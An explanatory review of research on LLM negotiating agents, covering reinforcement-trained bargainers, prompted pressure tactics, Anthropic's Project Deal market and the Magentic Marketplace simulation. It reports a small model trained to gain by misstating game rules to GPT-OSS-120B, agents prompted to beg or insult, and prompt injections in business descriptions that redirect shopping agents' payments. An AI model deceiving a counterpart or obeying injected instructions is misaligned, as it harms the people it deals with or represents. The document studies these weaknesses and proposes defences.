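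Training changed how the larger sellers opened negotiations. At the triple rate, the 31-billion-parameter seller named specific terms in its first message in 99.7 per cent of negotiations, while untrained sellers named any terms in theirs in at most 26 per cent. The trained seller's opening terms would have scored 0.76 if the buyer had accepted them unchanged, and the final deals scored about 0.13 less.

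At ten times the standard rate, the smallest model gained 0.05 on average over its untrained version, but mostly against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same model family as the buyers in training. It scored 0.175 higher against Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap for other versions of this size was at most 0.079. In 92 per cent of its turns, fragments of the seller's formal offer also leaked into the text that the buyer read.

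## Hard bargainers and manipulators against accommodating models

A bargainer is exploitable if a partner can profit from its predictable responses. One weakness is giving in to anyone who insists. In the ten-round demand game, insisting on 70 is profitable only if the partner yields within two lost rounds, so there is no risk in insisting against a partner that always yields at once. Qwen3-Max may have this weakness as a seller, since it kept the smallest share against every buyer. A bargainer can also lose by acting on claims it could have checked, or by continuing to cooperate with a partner that has stopped. Piche and colleagues call an agent robust if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that its partner is not cooperating.

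### A small model learns to mislead a larger one

In most of their experiments, Piche and colleagues trained agents against copies of themselves that changed as they did. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B against a frozen opponent, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. The two played Trust-and-Split, in which the player with the winning hand at rock, paper, scissors values the coins ten times as highly as the other player. Qwen's reward was its own points.

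Averaged over three runs, the learner did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to gain at GPT-OSS-120B's expense, and the gap kept growing. The learner sometimes misstated which hand wins. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, for instance, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and its partner should ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In a printed example, GPT-OSS-120B spent its reasoning on arithmetic and did not consider that the learner might be deceiving it.

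Under the game's rules, a deceiver can gain little compared with what its victim loses. The table gives average points per round, assuming each player holds the winning hand half the time.

| Behaviour | Learner | Fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Both leave all the coins to the winning hand | 50 | 50 |
| The learner gets all the coins in every round | 55 | 0 |
| Both demand all the coins | 27.5 | 27.5 |

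Even complete success would give the learner only 5 points more than honest cooperation, while the other player would lose 50. If the fixed model responded to lies by demanding everything, the learner's score would fall to 27.5 and it would no longer benefit from lying. GPT-OSS-120B received the learner's demands after every round and could have stopped cooperating in response, even if it accepted the claim about scissors. An operator could also prevent this particular deception by having an ordinary program work out the winning hand, so the partner's argument couldn't affect the result.

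The low reasoning effort limits what the experiment shows. GPT-OSS-120B almost certainly has the information that rock beats scissors, and might have rejected the false claim with a little more reasoning. In the voting talks of Sarker and colleagues, switching on reasoning eliminated Grok 4.1 Fast's agreements below a party's minimum. But the learner arrived at this claim because it worked on this opponent, and training against a more careful one might turn up a different weakness. Playing the finished learner against GPT-OSS-120B at high effort would show whether the trick still works, and further training at that setting would show whether the learner finds another.

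Low effort is also the cheaper setting, so companies may well choose it for routine negotiations. A similar attack on GPT-5 Nano at low effort began to succeed after about 150 steps, though Piche and colleagues ran this experiment only once, so the number of steps is uncertain. It took about 56 hours on a single graphics processor and $300 in model access fees, which many potential attackers could afford.

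### A fixed opponent that retaliates

The same kind of learner, however, could not exploit frozen agents that Piche and colleagues had trained with Advantage Alignment, their method for rewarding reciprocity. It learned to cooperate with them instead. This result is an average over eight runs and may not hold in every run. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment agents in each splitting game had turned out greedy, and if the frozen opponents included them, the learner had nothing to gain by cooperating in those runs.

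Unlike the other kind of opponent, the Advantage Alignment agents reciprocated and had practised the game. Retaliation is more likely than practice to explain their protection, because the agents trained on combined points had also practised and greedy partners still exploited them easily. An operator may not get the same protection just by asking a model to play tit-for-tat, which was not enough in the splitting games.

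### Begging, insults and warmth

Prompts can also make an agent put pressure on its partner. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* tested this in 2024 with the platform NegotiationArena, which has three games. In the first, two players trade from unequal stocks of two resources. In the second, they split $100 in at most eight turns, and both can make counteroffers. In the third, a seller whose cost is 40 haggles with a buyer willing to pay 60.

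Some sellers in the third game gave in without pressure. GPT-4 bought at an average price of 41, taking 19 of the 20 units of surplus. In about a fifth of its price games, GPT-3.5 apparently mistook the cost of 40 for its target price. A limit set in advance protects an agent only if the agent treats it as the worst acceptable price and aims for a better one.

The researchers then had GPT-4 play against itself, with 80 games per pairing in each scenario. The first player had an ordinary prompt. The second had either an ordinary prompt, an instruction to fake desperation and beg, or an instruction to be cunning and insult its opponent. Faking desperation could raise an agent's payoff by 20 per cent.

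Insults were riskier. In the $100 game, the hostile agent got the larger share in 82 per cent of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff was about $49, much the same as with an ordinary prompt. The average counts failed negotiations as zero, while the 82 per cent leaves them out. If the hostile agent's successful deals had averaged $70, for example, an overall average of $49 would mean that 30 per cent of its negotiations failed. Its opponent would then have averaged $21, so the insults would have hurt the opponent without helping the agent.

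GPT-4 could also lose money to a partner that was merely confused. In one game it offered GPT-3.5 a fair split, and GPT-3.5 replied with an exchange that was impossible under the rules. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice but ended up offering most of its money. The researchers suggest that someone could make such errors on purpose. An agent that never changed its offer in response to an invalid proposal would be protected against this.

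Friendliness involves a similar trade-off between the number of deals and the share in each. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the differences between them came from the prompts. Every agent negotiated with every other in three scenarios (the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer), for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The agents' instructions included the option to walk away.

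GPT-4.5 rated how much each prompt emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side. Agents with warmer prompts reached significantly more deals in all the scenarios. They also earned more points overall in the lease and the job offer, which involve several terms, but they earned fewer points than colder agents in the negotiations that ended in a deal. Dominant agents claimed more in those negotiations. Warmth therefore helped by preventing failed negotiations. A warm agent may simply give points away to a partner that would have agreed anyway.

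These are correlations between prompts and results, so they don't show that warmth caused the extra deals. The regressions included only warmth and dominance, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have given better instructions on preparation or concessions. Adding warm language to some copies of the same prompt would be a cleaner test.

### Stronger and weaker agents in one market

Pressure had less visible effect in a trial with newer models. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company set up for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each person had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a workplace chat system without consulting the employees. In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000,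 and the employees exchanged the actual goods after the trial.

Four versions of the market ran in parallel. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. The table shows how the model and the person's instructions affected prices. The median price was $12.

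| Comparison | Effect on price | p |
|---|---|---|
| Opus sells instead of Haiku | +$2.68 | .030 |
| Opus buys instead of Haiku | −$2.45 | .015 |
| Seller told to be aggressive, adjusted for asking price | about +$1 | .275 |
| Buyer told to be aggressive | +$0.56 | .778 |

Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than instructions, but the evidence for this comparison is weaker than the table suggests. The p-value for aggressive buyers implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as Opus did. In addition, owners chose their own instructions, while the company assigned the models at random.

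Aggressive sellers' goods sold for about $6 more on average, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Adjusting for asking price is right if they simply owned more valuable things, but if asking for a lot was part of how they bargained, the adjustment removes some of the effect it was meant to measure. The trial was also a mild test, since colleagues' agents in a friendly market had little reason to break off talks or insult each other.

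The stronger model's advantage is better established. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, and a weaker agent can also cost its owner money on individual sales. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 when several buyers competed for it, while a Haiku agent asked $40 and let the buyer talk it down to $35. A minimum price might not have prevented either loss, because an agent can still sell just above it. Owners keep more of the surplus if they check what similar goods sell for and set the asking price in advance.

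People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. The employees rated the fairness of the deals on a seven-point scale, where 4 was fair and each end meant that one side had been cheated. Haiku's deals averaged 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. These averages may hide dissatisfaction, because if one end meant unfair to the seller and the other unfair to the buyer, the ratings of Haiku's cheap sales and expensive purchases would cancel out. The employees also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. That difference could be chance, but with so few people, the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus.

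### Whether models concede more than people

The trial could not show how well people would have bargained for themselves. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024, in a chip-trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players take turns making three proposals each, offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and either of the other two players can accept.

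The comparison also included Bayesian agents, programs written specially for this game. Each starts with every possible combination of the other players' values and eliminates those that do not fit each acceptance or refusal. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The table covers the three-colour game, and its last two columns are averages for accepted proposals.

| Players | Share of the best possible total | Chips offered per chip requested | Proposer's gain |
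|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | 1.04 | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 1.77 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 1.39 | $0.33 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | 0.94 | $3.17 |

GPT-4o's groups did about as well in total as people, but the proposer gained much less from each accepted trade. People mostly offered to trade about one chip for one. Qian and colleagues conclude that the models make concessions to get their offers accepted, and suggest that training on cooperative conversations may be one cause.

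The proposer's gain is better evidence of a willingness to concede than the number of chips given away, since giving two chips worth 10 cents for one worth 90 is a good trade. But a low gain can also come from poor arithmetic. People's screens showed what their chips would be worth if someone accepted their proposal, while the printed prompt for a proposing model gave only the values and holdings needed to calculate this. In the game with two colours, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accepted proposals cost it 31 cents on average, despite an instruction never to propose a trade at a loss. Those trades look more like mistakes than a willingness to concede. Giving the models the same calculation as people would distinguish arithmetic mistakes from concessions.

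Not every later model gave away many chips for few. About 90 per cent of the offers from two newer but smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, were one chip for one chip, with almost no gain for the proposer. They rarely offered a trade at a loss, so they were less generous than the older models, but their groups still earned less than people or GPT-4o. They also had trouble proposing valid trades.

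None of this directly shows that a hard bargainer would exploit GPT-4o, because people, models and programs each played only with their own kind. A group with one Bayesian agent and two GPT-4o agents would test it. The Bayesian agent might do very well, since it learns from each reply what the others will accept. It might also do worse than expected, because it assumes that the others accept every profitable trade and never lose money on purpose or by mistake.

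### False claims and first offers

Sellers in an open market can also influence a model through their advertising. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which some agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. The smaller version has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks about prices and services, receives proposals and pays for one. If the purchase lacks even one required item or service, the agent earns nothing from it and still has to pay.

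To test manipulation, the researchers changed how a business described itself. Some descriptions claimed false awards, invented thousands of satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the model in text it should treat only as information. The milder version told the customer's agent always to choose this business. The stronger one imitated an emergency message and told the agent not to contact competitors.

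Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of these tactics almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest business. False awards and invented customers also won it more payments from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. The descriptions in this test were fixed, but a business that could train against a frozen shopping agent, as the Qwen model did against GPT-OSS-120B, might find wording that works on the more resistant models too.

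Prompt injection also worked in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, whose scenarios had no advertising. An agent that negotiates in ordinary language has to read its opponent's messages, so ignoring advertisements doesn't remove the danger. For factual claims such as an award, Bansal and colleagues point to trust systems that a marketplace could provide. An agent could then check a credential with the marketplace instead of judging whether the description sounds plausible.

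All the models, including those that resisted false claims, chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time. Even Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 compared proposals most, but when hiring contractors it still chose the first in 60 per cent of cases and the third in 13 per cent. Businesses selling to such models gain more from answering quickly than from lowering their prices.

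An agent loses nothing by taking the first offer if later offers are no better. This may have been the case in a related test of whether the order of search results matters, where the businesses were identical, if their proposals were also equally good. Other results suggest that the habit can harm customers. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers in the larger restaurant market fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that with a long list, an early proposal is more likely to come from an unsuitable business, and the agent then accepts it. The longer text may also have confused the models, so the habit may account for only part of the loss.

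A marketplace could test this by withholding proposals until several have arrived and then showing them together. An operator could also give the agent a maximum price and a minimum number of offers to compare, and have a separate program block any payment that breaks either rule. For expensive purchases, Bansal and colleagues favour leaving the final decision to a person.
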